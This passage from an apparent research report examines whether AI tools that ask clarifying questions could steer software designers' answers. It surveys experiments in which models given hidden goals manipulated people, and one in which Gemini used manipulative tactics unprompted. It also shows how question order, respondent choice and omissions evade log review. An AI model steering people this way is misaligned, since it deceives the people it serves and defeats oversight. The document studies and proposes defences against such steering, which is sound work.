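A specification tool could do the same with test cases. Suppose 30 out of 100 draft specifications match what the hospital intends, and the designer approves a draft if it is at least 50% likely to be right. The tool chooses a demonstration that all 30 correct drafts and 30 of the 70 wrong ones pass. The designer therefore approves all 60 drafts that pass, half of which are wrong, even though the demonstration was real and the designer understood how the tool had chosen it.

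The more certainty the designer demands, the fewer drafts the system can get approved. If a share p of drafts is correct, and the designer approves only drafts whose probability of being correct is at least t, the system can get at most p/t of all drafts approved (as long as p is below t). With p = 30%, the limit is 60% of drafts at t = 50%, 40% at t = 75%, and 33% at t = 90%. If the designer demands near certainty, a demonstration can get few drafts approved beyond the correct ones.

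Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender gains from persuasion if the receiver wouldn't otherwise take the desired action and a small change in belief wouldn't alter the receiver's decision. The prosecutor can then make some defendants look more innocent without losing any convictions, because the judge would have acquitted them anyway. A designer who already approves everything doesn't meet the first condition, so there is no need to persuade them.

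### What a tired or trusting designer gets wrong

The fixed average depends on strong assumptions about the receiver, the person the sender tries to persuade. As Little (2023) notes in an overview of formal models of persuasion, the receiver understands the sender's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that both sides start with the same beliefs and that the sender cannot hide a result after seeing it.

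A tired designer is likely to break the first assumption, because working out why the system chose a case takes more effort than judging the case. Suppose a wrong draft passes half of all test cases, and the system shows the designer two cases that the draft passes. If the system picked them at random, the probability that the draft is right rises from 30% to 63%:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.63.

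If the system searched for two cases that the draft would pass, it could find them for almost any draft, so the probability that the draft is right should stay close to 30%. A designer who assumes the cases were chosen at random will approve all 100 drafts, including the 70 wrong ones. This designer's average belief that a draft is right rises from 30% to 63%, which could not happen if the designer allowed for the selection. The system also conceals the cases that failed, so it no longer reports honestly in the sense the model requires.

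A trusting designer may believe that 60% of drafts are right when only 30% are, and will then approve a draft without any demonstration. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, examines what happens when the two sides start with different beliefs. In one of its examples, a politician cannot gain by running a policy experiment to persuade a bureaucrat if the two start with the same beliefs, so any gain would have to come from a difference in their initial beliefs.

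A system may not know the designer's initial beliefs either, and this can work in the designer's favour. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know how common guilt is. If only 20% of defendants were guilty and the prosecutor still used the investigation designed for 30%, only about 37% of incriminated defendants would be guilty, so the judge would acquit everyone. A tool that asks the same designer hundreds of questions has many more chances to learn how sceptical that person is.

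### When a system would gain from steering

The order of the questions, which ones are left out and who is asked all affect the outcome, even if the system makes these choices at random. Whether it has an incentive to use them to favor a particular outcome depends on how its developers score it.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for whether a system can have an incentive to influence a variable. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, including the system's decision and its score, then removes arrows that carry useless information to the decision. An incentive to influence a variable is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the score. If there is such a chain, whether the incentive actually exists depends on the numerical values in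 the particular case. The test covers a single decision, so it applies only roughly to a series of questions.

Suppose the developers reward the system when a verification tool proves that the pump meets the specification. The designer's answer then affects the score by changing the specification. In an example with invented numbers, the proof succeeds 95% of the time if nurse doses don't count and 60% of the time if they do. The pharmacist is 70% likely to say that they count, and the ward manager 30%. The expected success rate is 70.5% if the system asks the pharmacist and 84.5% if it asks the ward manager. Choosing the ward manager therefore raises the rate by 14 percentage points without making the system any better at building pumps.

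If the developers instead scored the pump against what the hospital intended, the answer would still matter because it helps the system build the right pump, but the system would gain from making answers more accurate rather than more convenient. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar distinction between influencing a variable to obtain information and influencing it to control the score directly. However, developers seldom have an independent record of what the hospital intended, and if they had one, the system would not need to ask. They may therefore score the pump against the elicited specification, which gives the system an incentive to steer the answers.

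A reward for finishing quickly favours asking fewer questions, asking people who respond quickly, and recommending answers that need no follow-up, though it doesn't by itself favour any particular reading. When all four combinations were equally likely, the agent on the grid chose the father over the mother because he was closer. Going to him raised the agent's estimate of its own score from 5.0 to 5.2, but its score according to the mother's answer was only 2.45.

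The two rewards are worse in combination. A system that assumes nurse doses don't count, without asking anyone, has a 95% chance of a successful proof and saves the time a question would take, so any question can only lower its score. Socrates has a weaker incentive for speed, since it prefers simple questions that eliminate many candidates, but its formula doesn't reward it for ending up with one candidate rather than another.

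Developers can also reward steering without noticing. Suppose a team tests ten versions of the instructions that tell a model how to ask questions, and keeps the version that leads to the most successful proofs. If one version happens to ask about nurse doses in a way that usually produces the reading that is easier to prove, the team is likely to keep it, even if the model never predicts an answer or plans ahead.

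## Evidence that people can be steered, and whether AI systems would do it

No published study appears to have observed an AI system steering people through its choice of clarifying questions. Several experiments show that software can steer people by other means, such as the order of events, the explanation next to a recommendation, or plain argument. In nearly all of them the researchers gave the software its goal, so they provide much more evidence about whether a system could steer a designer than about whether it would.

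### A program that learned to steer from people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program that learned to steer people. They first trained a neural network to predict a person's next choice from that person's earlier choices and rewards. They then used this simulated person to train a second program, the *adversary*, by trial and error, giving it points whenever the simulated person behaved as they wanted. They tested the adversary on real people only after this training.

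In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a choice sometimes earned them a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. The researchers trained it to make people prefer one square, using data from 484 people, and tested it on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time. Simulations suggest that it assigned rewards to the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square and see them.

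A second task more closely resembles choosing the order of questions. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the 35 rare ones. The adversary could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about the person doing the task. People made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more error-prone, but still spread them out, probably because a dense cluster would have kept people alert.

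A specification tool could likewise hold the question about nurse doses until the designer has answered a dozen trivial ones. Each question would still be honest and worth asking. The adversary increased the number of errors without favouring a particular kind, but that would be enough to steer the answer to a question with two options, because any error selects the other reading.

The third task was a ten-round investment game. The person decided how much money to entrust to the adversary, the experimenters tripled it, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot in the early rounds and then much less. A tool could build trust in the same way by starting with a few sensible recommendations. The study in which radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones suggests that designers might then accept bad recommendations.

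The participants had no reason to prefer either square, whereas a designer who knows the hospital's policy on nurse doses has a reason to resist being steered. The adversary also needed a good model of its targets. Another adversary, which Dezfouli and colleagues trained to exploit a standard learning algorithm, drew the simulated person to the target 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on human data. A tool's developers would therefore need many recorded answers from designers, which a widely used tool collects anyway.

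### Changing the explanation

Spec Kit shows a short argument with each recommendation. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether someone could steer people by changing only the explanation for an AI's recommendation. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. The AI recommended an answer and showed how much each piece of information had counted towards it.

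For each task, the researchers recorded 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people and trained a model that predicted such decisions with 65 to 79% accuracy. They then adjusted the displayed weights until the model predicted the decision they wanted, while ensuring that the weights still supported the AI's recommendation overall. In the income task, for example, they wanted people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners.

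In three of the four tasks, new participants who saw these altered explanations made significantly more unfair decisions than people who saw standard explanations, but they rated the explanations as no less useful, transparent or trustworthy. Li and Yin also used the method to push people towards decisions that were probably correct, which improved accuracy in three of the four tasks.

The experiment is closer to writing a recommendation than to choosing a question. Its participants were also online workers judging strangers from a few facts, and they couldn't check whether "age" had counted as much as the screen showed. A designer, by contrast, can look up whether most pumps leave nurse doses out of the limit. Still, the method needed strikingly little data, with at most about 1,200 recorded decisions for any task.

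### Conversations with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss either purchases or emotional problems with GPT-4o. Each problem had four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant. The researchers told the second group's assistant that it would earn 100 points for moving the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third group's assistant had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics.

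| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Purchases: participants who mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
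| Emotional problems: participants who mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The paper's abstract gives different purchase rates from the table, 62.3% with the hidden goal and 35.8% with the neutral assistant. The table's figures are more likely to be right, since they and the share of people who did not switch add up to 100%. Either way, a hidden goal given in a few lines of instruction made a large difference, and the list of tactics added little to it.

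Few participants mentioned signs of influence. The researchers did not ask about it directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

The size of this effect may not carry over to specification questions, because the setting was quite different. Participants chose unbranded products for an imaginary shopper, with no budget or preferences of their own. The assistant could argue for ten turns and sometimes made things up. The version with the list of tactics did so in 3.9% of its messages about purchases. A tool that asks a two-option question has much less room to argue or make things up.

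In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

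That advantage came from how much the AI wrote. Without restrictions, it wrote about 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly 50 words per message and a human writing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A specification question is about as short as those restricted messages. But short messages still had an effect, since the coached debaters shifted agreement by 9.7 points.

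People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Designers should be better at spotting false claims about their own hospital, but perhaps not about "industry practice".

### Accidental and goal-directed steering

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user cannot see. Steering, as the term has been used so far, is broader because it can also be accidental.

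A tool could easily end up steering designers by accident, through sensible design choices. Suppose a team keeps the questions that designers answer fastest. "Should the limit apply to each clock hour?" takes less thought than a question about doses at 1:59 and 2:01, so the team keeps it, and more designers approve a clock-hour limit. Or suppose the team trains the tool on designers' ratings. Language models already show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users and reinforce their views, and designers may give higher ratings to questions that assume they were right. The tool would then ask fewer questions that reveal mistakes.

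In goal-directed steering, the system selects questions because of the reading they lead to. The two can look identical in any one project, but they behave differently when the goal changes. If a tool favours the clock hour because the clock-hour question is quick to answer, it will go on favouring it when the rolling limit becomes the more profitable reading, whereas a tool that steers towards profit will switch to the rolling limit.

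Whether a tool biases answers by accident or steers them toward a goal matters more for finding a remedy than for the patient. An accidental bias stays the same until someone changes the tool, so a team that measures it once can correct it. Goal-directed steering may continue by another method when the team blocks the first. For example, a tool that is no longer allowed to choose whom to ask could change the order of its questions instead.

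### What models do with a goal, and without one

A Google DeepMind study came closer to testing whether a model is inclined to manipulate people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In another they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A comparison group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to the model.

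Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the goal. So Gemini sometimes used such tactics without being told to. But the experiments always gave it a side to argue for, so they cannot show how often it would manipulate people in ordinary use.

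The eight tactics also don't cover the choices that matter most for specification questions, such as whom to ask and what to mention. A tool that asked the ward manager instead of the pharmacist, or never mentioned the rolling hour, would score zero on all eight.

Developers have begun to publish results of this kind. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model and its tests, includes results on harmful manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues explain the methods behind them. Several other developers now mention manipulation or related behaviour in their model cards or rules for model behaviour. These disclosures are useful, but a low reported rate of manipulative language would give little information about how the model selects questions.

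*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied a setting closer to everyday use, in which 1,035 people asked an assistant for help with matters such as careers, money, privacy and health. The assistant either supported their wellbeing or subtly steered them towards something that benefited the system's owner. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, agents with hidden incentives can measurably change people's beliefs in such conversations, at least in the short term. Here too, the researchers gave the assistant its incentive.

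Models will pursue a hidden goal if someone gives them one, and at least one recent model does so partly by manipulative means that nobody requested. The case that matters here is a model that merely benefits from one reading of the specification, and it is unknown whether such a model would start choosing its questions to favor that reading.

### Do present tools have a reason to steer?

A sceptic can fairly say that today's tools have no incentive to favour one reading of a specification over another. A typical example from another field is *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026), a program that asks investors questions to recommend a portfolio. It selects questions for what the answers would reveal about the investor's preferences, and is evaluated on *regret*, or how much worse the recommended portfolio is for the investor than the best available one. Steering would not help a system scored this way,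 because a distorted answer leads to a worse recommendation and a lower score.

The researchers could calculate that score because the investors were simulated and their preferences were known. Developers of specification tools seldom have a record of designers' preferences. If they reward successful proofs instead, steering designers can increase the tool's reward, as in the example of the pharmacist and the ward manager.

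People can also give an AI system a goal. Sabour and colleagues turned GPT-4o from a helpful adviser into a manipulative one with only a prompt. A company that sells an add-on for rolling dose limits could put a similar prompt into its specification tool. The sceptic seems to be right about the tools described so far, judging by their documentation, but a new prompt could be enough to change that.

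### Does expertise protect designers?

Unlike designers, most participants in these experiments did not know the field they were asked about. Knowledge seems to help somewhat. In the persuasion study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

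How much expertise helps probably depends on the method of steering. An anaesthetist will notice a false statement about painkillers. If a tool asks five good questions and leaves out a sixth, the omission is harder to notice because nothing on the screen is wrong. If the hospital has never decided whether nurse doses count, the anaesthetist has no policy to check the tool's suggestion against.

### Would a log reveal steering?

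Tools can record every question and answer, so a reviewer who checks the record afterwards would spot at least crude manipulation, such as false urgency or an invented regulation.

Steering can be hard to spot in a log of individually reasonable questions. In the task with the rare shapes, each shape was ordinary, and only their distribution over the session revealed the adversary. In the policy experiments, Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A reviewer who counted suspicious phrases would have judged one set of conversations much safer than the other, even though their effects differed little.

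Bias in whom a tool chooses to ask is easier to detect across many projects. Suppose a tool can ask either the pharmacist or the ward manager and can predict which of them will give the convenient answer. It picks that person 70% of the time, whereas an even-handed tool would do so half the time. A hospital with five projects could not detect the bias, because an even-handed tool would have a 19% chance of picking the convenient person in at least four of them. The chance of it doing so in at least 70 of 100 projects is only about 1 in 25,000, so the developer could detect the bias even though no single customer could.

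Even then, the log would have to record, besides the questions and answers, whom else the tool could have asked and which answer it predicted from each. The tilt might also have an innocent cause, such as ward managers replying faster and happening to give the convenient answer more often.

### Do the effects shrink outside the laboratory?

Some of these effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people outside a study would listen to a chatbot's arguments for that long. Effects also vary with the subject. In the experiments on food supplements, people who talked to the version of Gemini that had only a goal were less likely than people who read the cards to become more convinced.

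Fading matters less for a specification, though. An attitude has to last until election day to affect a vote, whereas a designer's answer takes effect as soon as the tool discards the other readings. A designer who changes their mind a week later would have to remember the question and reopen it.

Real stakes do not remove the effect either, at least when they are small. In another of the persuasion experiments, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. A designer may think harder about a patient's overdose than participants did about £1. But designers answering their fortieth question of the month may also think less hard than someone in a paid study.

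### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the same ambiguous specification to many designers and vary only the hidden goal of the system that questions them. For the pump, each designer would receive a description of a hospital. A quarter of the descriptions would state that the hospital's policy is to count nurse doses, a quarter would state that its policy is not to count them, and half would not mention nurse doses.

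Three versions of the same model would ask the questions, with the same limit of five. One would have instructions to find out what the hospital wants. The second would have a hidden goal of making nurse doses count, and the third the opposite goal. Among the designers whose hospital has a policy, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Questioner's hidden goal | Specifications in which nurse doses count |
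|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Make nurse doses count | 60% |
| Make nurse doses not count | 40% |

The correct figure in every row is 50%. The first row would suggest an accidental tilt of five points against counting nurse doses. The 20-point gap between the other two rows would measure how far a goal can move the outcome, and any tilt that all versions share roughly cancels out. About 100 designers per goal would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Hospitals without a policy have no correct figure, but the gap would still show who really made the decision.

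The experiment should also separate the ways of steering. In the first and strictest version, the model could only choose and order questions from a list approved by independent engineers. In the second, it could word the questions itself, and in the third, it could also recommend answers. If the gap appeared only in the third version, choosing the questions would be a minor danger compared with recommending answers.

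Researchers have already isolated the effect of wording. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's choices between two examples of behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that varies only the question people answer about two paths. Candidate questions included "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?". The research team ranked the candidates by how well they expected each to draw answers towards a particular theory of how people form preferences. The pump experiment would also need to vary only the question, with a model in place of the research team.

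Reviewers could then read the logs and guess which of the two hidden goals each questioner had. If they were right only about half the time, the logs would offer little protection.

All this would test whether a model can steer designers. To test whether it would do so without being told to, the researchers would leave the hidden goal out of the instructions and tell the model only that its score depends on a successful proof. For half the designers, the proof would be easier if nurse doses count, and for the other half if they don't. If the model's questions pushed answers towards whichever reading was easier to prove, it would be steering to raise its score. If they pushed answers towards the same reading in both halves, the bias would be accidental.

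Designers in both halves should also learn which reading is easier to prove. Ease of proof is a legitimate reason to prefer a reading, and a model that openly gives this reason informs the designers. Any effect of the information itself has to be measured separately, for example with designers who get the same information and a fixed list of questions.

Researchers could try the inclination test cheaply with simulated designers, since part of the result is which questions the model asks. They would still need real people eventually, because a simulation could not show whether engineers would be misled. It could also exaggerate the problem. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced participants with simulated ones, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real people.

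## Ways to keep answers reliable, and how well they work

Until someone runs that experiment, teams have to choose safeguards on weaker evidence. Hospitals have tested using fewer, better alerts, and researchers have tested ways to make people think before they accept advice. Most measures against steering are still proposals.

### Fewer questions, ranked by consequence

Asking fewer questions is meant to reduce alert fatigue. A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested the medical equivalent by warning physicians about a drug combination only if it was high-risk in intensive care. The units adopted the new system in random order. Across 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations given fell by 12% after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5 to 18%). This outcome is more useful than a response rate because it measures what patients received. But only five of the nine units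 had used drug-combination warnings before, so the result combines the effects of removing useless warnings and introducing good ones.

A tool could instead keep every question and label the serious ones. The evidence for labelling is mixed. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared hospital clinicians whose software sorted warnings by severity with others whose software did not. Clinicians with sorted warnings accepted 100% of the most severe ones, compared with 34% for the others, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. The 100% rate may mean that the software left clinicians little choice.

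*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 papers on medication alerts. Sorting alerts by severity did not appear to raise acceptance, nor did requiring prescribers to give a reason for an override. Prescribers followed about 39% of the advice in pop-ups that interrupted them and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways, often by a pharmacist who had seen the alert first. This comparison covers only 22 studies of different systems, so the pop-ups may also have contained worse advice. Still, unlike a severity label, a pharmacist can discard irrelevant alerts before the prescriber sees them.

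A specification tool should therefore drop trivial questions instead of marking the others "critical". But every dropped question becomes an assumption, so the ranking has to be sound. If a model does the ranking, as in Spec Kit, it may be overconfident and drop the question about nurse doses. The hospital's safety staff could rate the possible harm instead, though this would take some of their time.

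### Questions that people can answer

The question that is most informative in theory may be one that people answer badly. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that is learning how fast its owner would like it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. If the robot tries to eliminate half of the possibilities, it asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, and hardly anyone can tell.

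Their method chooses the question with the highest *information gain*:

I = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | ω, Q)].

Here Q is the question, q the answer and ω what the person really wants. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the software's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if what the person wanted were known, averaged over everything the person might want. A good question is one the person can answer easily but whose answer the software can't easily predict.

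Suppose the pump's tool has two questions that would each split the remaining readings evenly. Designers get the one about doses at 1:59 and 2:01 wrong 5% of the time. They get the other, about two doses 57 minutes apart under a limit with 6-minute blocks, wrong 40% of the time. Both questions have a disambiguation power of 1/2, but the information gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the first and 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits for the second, a difference of about 25 times.

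Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with 15 people in two computer simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by the older method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the software learned from them. With simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew, choosing questions by information gain led to fewer wrong answers, and adding an "About Equal" option reduced them further.

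The software also stops asking when no remaining question offers enough information to justify the burden of asking it. Unlike the question budget worked out earlier, this stopping rule measures information rather than harm, so a bit about screen brightness counts as much as a bit about overdoses. A specification tool would have to weight each bit by what depends on it. It would also need to know how often designers get each kind of question wrong, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of the person.

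An important question is worth asking even if designers find it hard to answer. If they struggle with "Should the limit use a sliding window?", the tool can ask about the two doses instead.

### Free answers, random order and no suggestion

A tool can ask an open question before it shows any options, such as "The patient received 10 mg at 1:59 and requests another 10 mg at 2:01. What should the pump do, and why?" This mainly helps when the options omit the interpretation the designer wants, because the designer can still describe it. The reason matters as much as the answer, since many interpretations can give the same answer in one case.

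*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a similar approach in robotics, in which a robot learns from people's own demonstrations of a task as well as from their choices between options. But free answers have drawbacks. In the Socrates study, students did much worse when they had to produce an output themselves than when they chose from a list, mostly because producing it was tedious. A sentence about the pump is less work to produce than a table, but it may be ambiguous, and the tool has to interpret it. Asking for a free answer first and then offering the list might combine the advantages of both, but the Socrates study did not test this.

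Randomising the order of the options stops order effects from favouring the same reading every time, and lets developers measure those effects by comparing answers across orders. It doesn't make any single answer more accurate, since one option still has to come first. The benefit may be small, because the large experiment on programming students found no detectable order effect with two options. Randomising takes almost no effort, although designers who are used to finding "keep as it is" at the top may occasionally pick the wrong option.

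Removing the suggested answer prevents rubber-stamping, because the designer has nothing to accept, but it also takes away the help of correct suggestions. That help matters less when the designer has better information than the tool, as is usually the case with the hospital's intention. An experiment on diets, described next, measured both effects.

### Deciding before seeing advice

*Cognitive forcing* means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended replacements, but it misidentified the main ingredient a quarter of the time.

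Some participants saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which either made them decide first and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, or made them click to see it. A third group had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
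| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy by 0.66 standard deviations, which is between the usual thresholds for a medium and a large effect. It recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Removing the advice protected people best from the AI's errors but made them do worse overall. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that deciding first works better than waiting.

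Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. The more people liked and trusted an interface, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a team that chooses its interface by user ratings may pick one that protects designers less.

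Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got both ingredients right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase.

Other results are less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people's judgements of the risk of violence in psychiatry. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that appeared after people had seen the AI's work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to imagine what would happen if a key step failed or changed,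 a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who imagined changes, but no group did significantly better than the one that just clicked "Proceed".

Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. People solved 33% without ChatGPT, 49% when they could consult it from the start, and 67% when they could answer first and consult it afterwards. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and those who answered first consulted it about twice as often, so part of the gain may have come from more people copying a correct answer. Copying would have hurt them if the answer had been wrong.

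Even if deciding first doesn't make designers think harder, it lets the tool record their own answer before a suggestion can influence it. If they then switch to the suggested reading, the tool can prompt them to explain why. But this adds a step to every question, and a designer with no prior view may feel bound by a hasty first answer.

### Several respondents

A second respondent can catch slips and mistakes peculiar to one person. Suppose two people each answer a two-option question wrongly 11.5% of the time, the overall error rate in the Socrates study. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1.3% of the time, and they disagree on 20% of questions. If half of the errors come from a misconception that they share, both are wrong about 6% of the time, and the tool can't detect those errors by comparing their answers because the answers match.

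Asking more than one designer the same question only works if they answer separately. In the NASA flight experiments, adding a second person to watch the same displays did not reduce errors. The designers should also have different backgrounds, so that they are less likely to share a misconception.

People with different backgrounds may disagree because they want different things, as the ward manager and the anaesthetist did about the hour. In that case neither has made a mistake, and someone with authority has to decide. The record should name that person. Asking both people also means the tool no longer chooses whom to ask. It requires twice as many answers, plus a conversation whenever they differ.

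### Planted questions and reversed suggestions

The measures so far try to prevent bad answers, but two others estimate how bad the answers are. One is the *planted question*, whose correct answer the team already knows. If the tool attaches a wrong recommendation to it, the share of designers who accept that recommendation estimates r, the probability of rubber-stamping in the acceptance model. Anthropic's permission experiment worked much like this, but it used a dangerous command instead of a wrong recommendation, and most testers approved the command.

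The team can plant a question only if it already knows the answer, perhaps from the hospital's signed instructions. Planted questions are probably easier than open ones, so they may make designers look more careful than they are.

*Reversed suggestions* need no known answer. The tool asks a two-option question twice, recommending one reading the first time and the other reading later. In the acceptance model, a designer always accepts a right recommendation and accepts a wrong one with probability r. One of the two recommendations must be right, so the probability of accepting both is

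1 × r = r.

It doesn't matter how often the tool's ordinary recommendations are right. It also doesn't matter whether the designer rubber-stamps once or both times, because the designer would have accepted the right recommendation anyway.

Suppose designers accept both recommendations in 10 out of 40 pairs. Then r = 10/40 = 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.40. The team can then use r and the ordinary acceptance rate to estimate p, the share of ordinary recommendations that are right. If designers accept 97% of ordinary recommendations, then p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.97, so p is 96%.

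Honest mistakes complicate the estimate. If designers who think about a question still get it wrong 11.5% of the time, independently on each occasion, then designers overall accept both recommendations in 31% of pairs, up from 25% in the simple model, and reject both in about 6%, up from zero. A designer may also reject both because neither reading is the intended one, so the tool should follow up on these pairs.

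Memory distorts the estimate in the other direction, because a designer who remembers the first answer may repeat it without thinking, and the matching answers then look like careful checking. The tool can make this less likely by changing the doses and times in the second question and asking it on another day.

Developers with many customers can avoid repeats by recommending "nurse doses count" to a random half of designers and "nurse doses do not count" to the rest. If a share p of designers wants nurse doses to count, the two acceptance rates are p + (1 − p)r and (1 − p) + pr, which add up to 1 + r. If 85% accept the first recommendation and 40% accept the second, the sum is 125%, so r is again 0.25.

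### What these tests cost

Forty pairs require 40 extra questions. At one pair per project, a single designer would need 40 projects to produce an estimate as rough as the one above. The developer can pool answers from many designers, but the average hides the difference between those who always check and those who never do. The extra questions also add to the fatigue they are supposed to measure. If a session has room for five questions, one planted question takes a fifth of it.

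Wrong recommendations can also do harm, so the tool must keep answers to planted questions out of the specification. If a designer accepts both recommendations in a pair, the tool must ask the question again without a recommendation before anyone builds on the answer.

If designers recognise the planted questions, the test underestimates r. Suppose the true r is 0.5, but designers spot half of the planted questions and answer those carefully. They then accept 25% of the planted wrong recommendations, so the developer concludes that r is 0.25. If 70% of the tool's recommendations are right, the developer will believe that 90% of accepted ones are right, when the true figure is 82%.

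Tests that look like ordinary questions are harder to spot. Instead of testing designers in secret, the team can tell them that some questions are tests without revealing which. This might make designers check everything more carefully, because they can no longer assume the recommendation is usually right. It might also make them dismiss good recommendations as tricks. To find out, an experiment would have to compare the error rate on ordinary questions with and without test questions mixed in. The permission experiment used only one planted command per session, so its results can't answer this question.

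### Measures against steering

Everything so far protects designers who answer badly. Four other measures limit how far a tool can steer those who answer well.

The first way is for the team to write down, before anyone answers, the rules the tool will use to choose the questions, their order and the respondents. The rules can still adapt to the answers, for example by always asking next about the most harmful unresolved ambiguity. A reviewer can then rerun the rules on the recorded answers and check that they produce the same questions. The main evidence is that the simulated agent on a grid stopped avoiding inconvenient answers once a default policy, fixed in advance, determined what counted as the right career. Fixed rules are less flexible, so designers need a way to add questions or correct answers, with a note of who did so and why.

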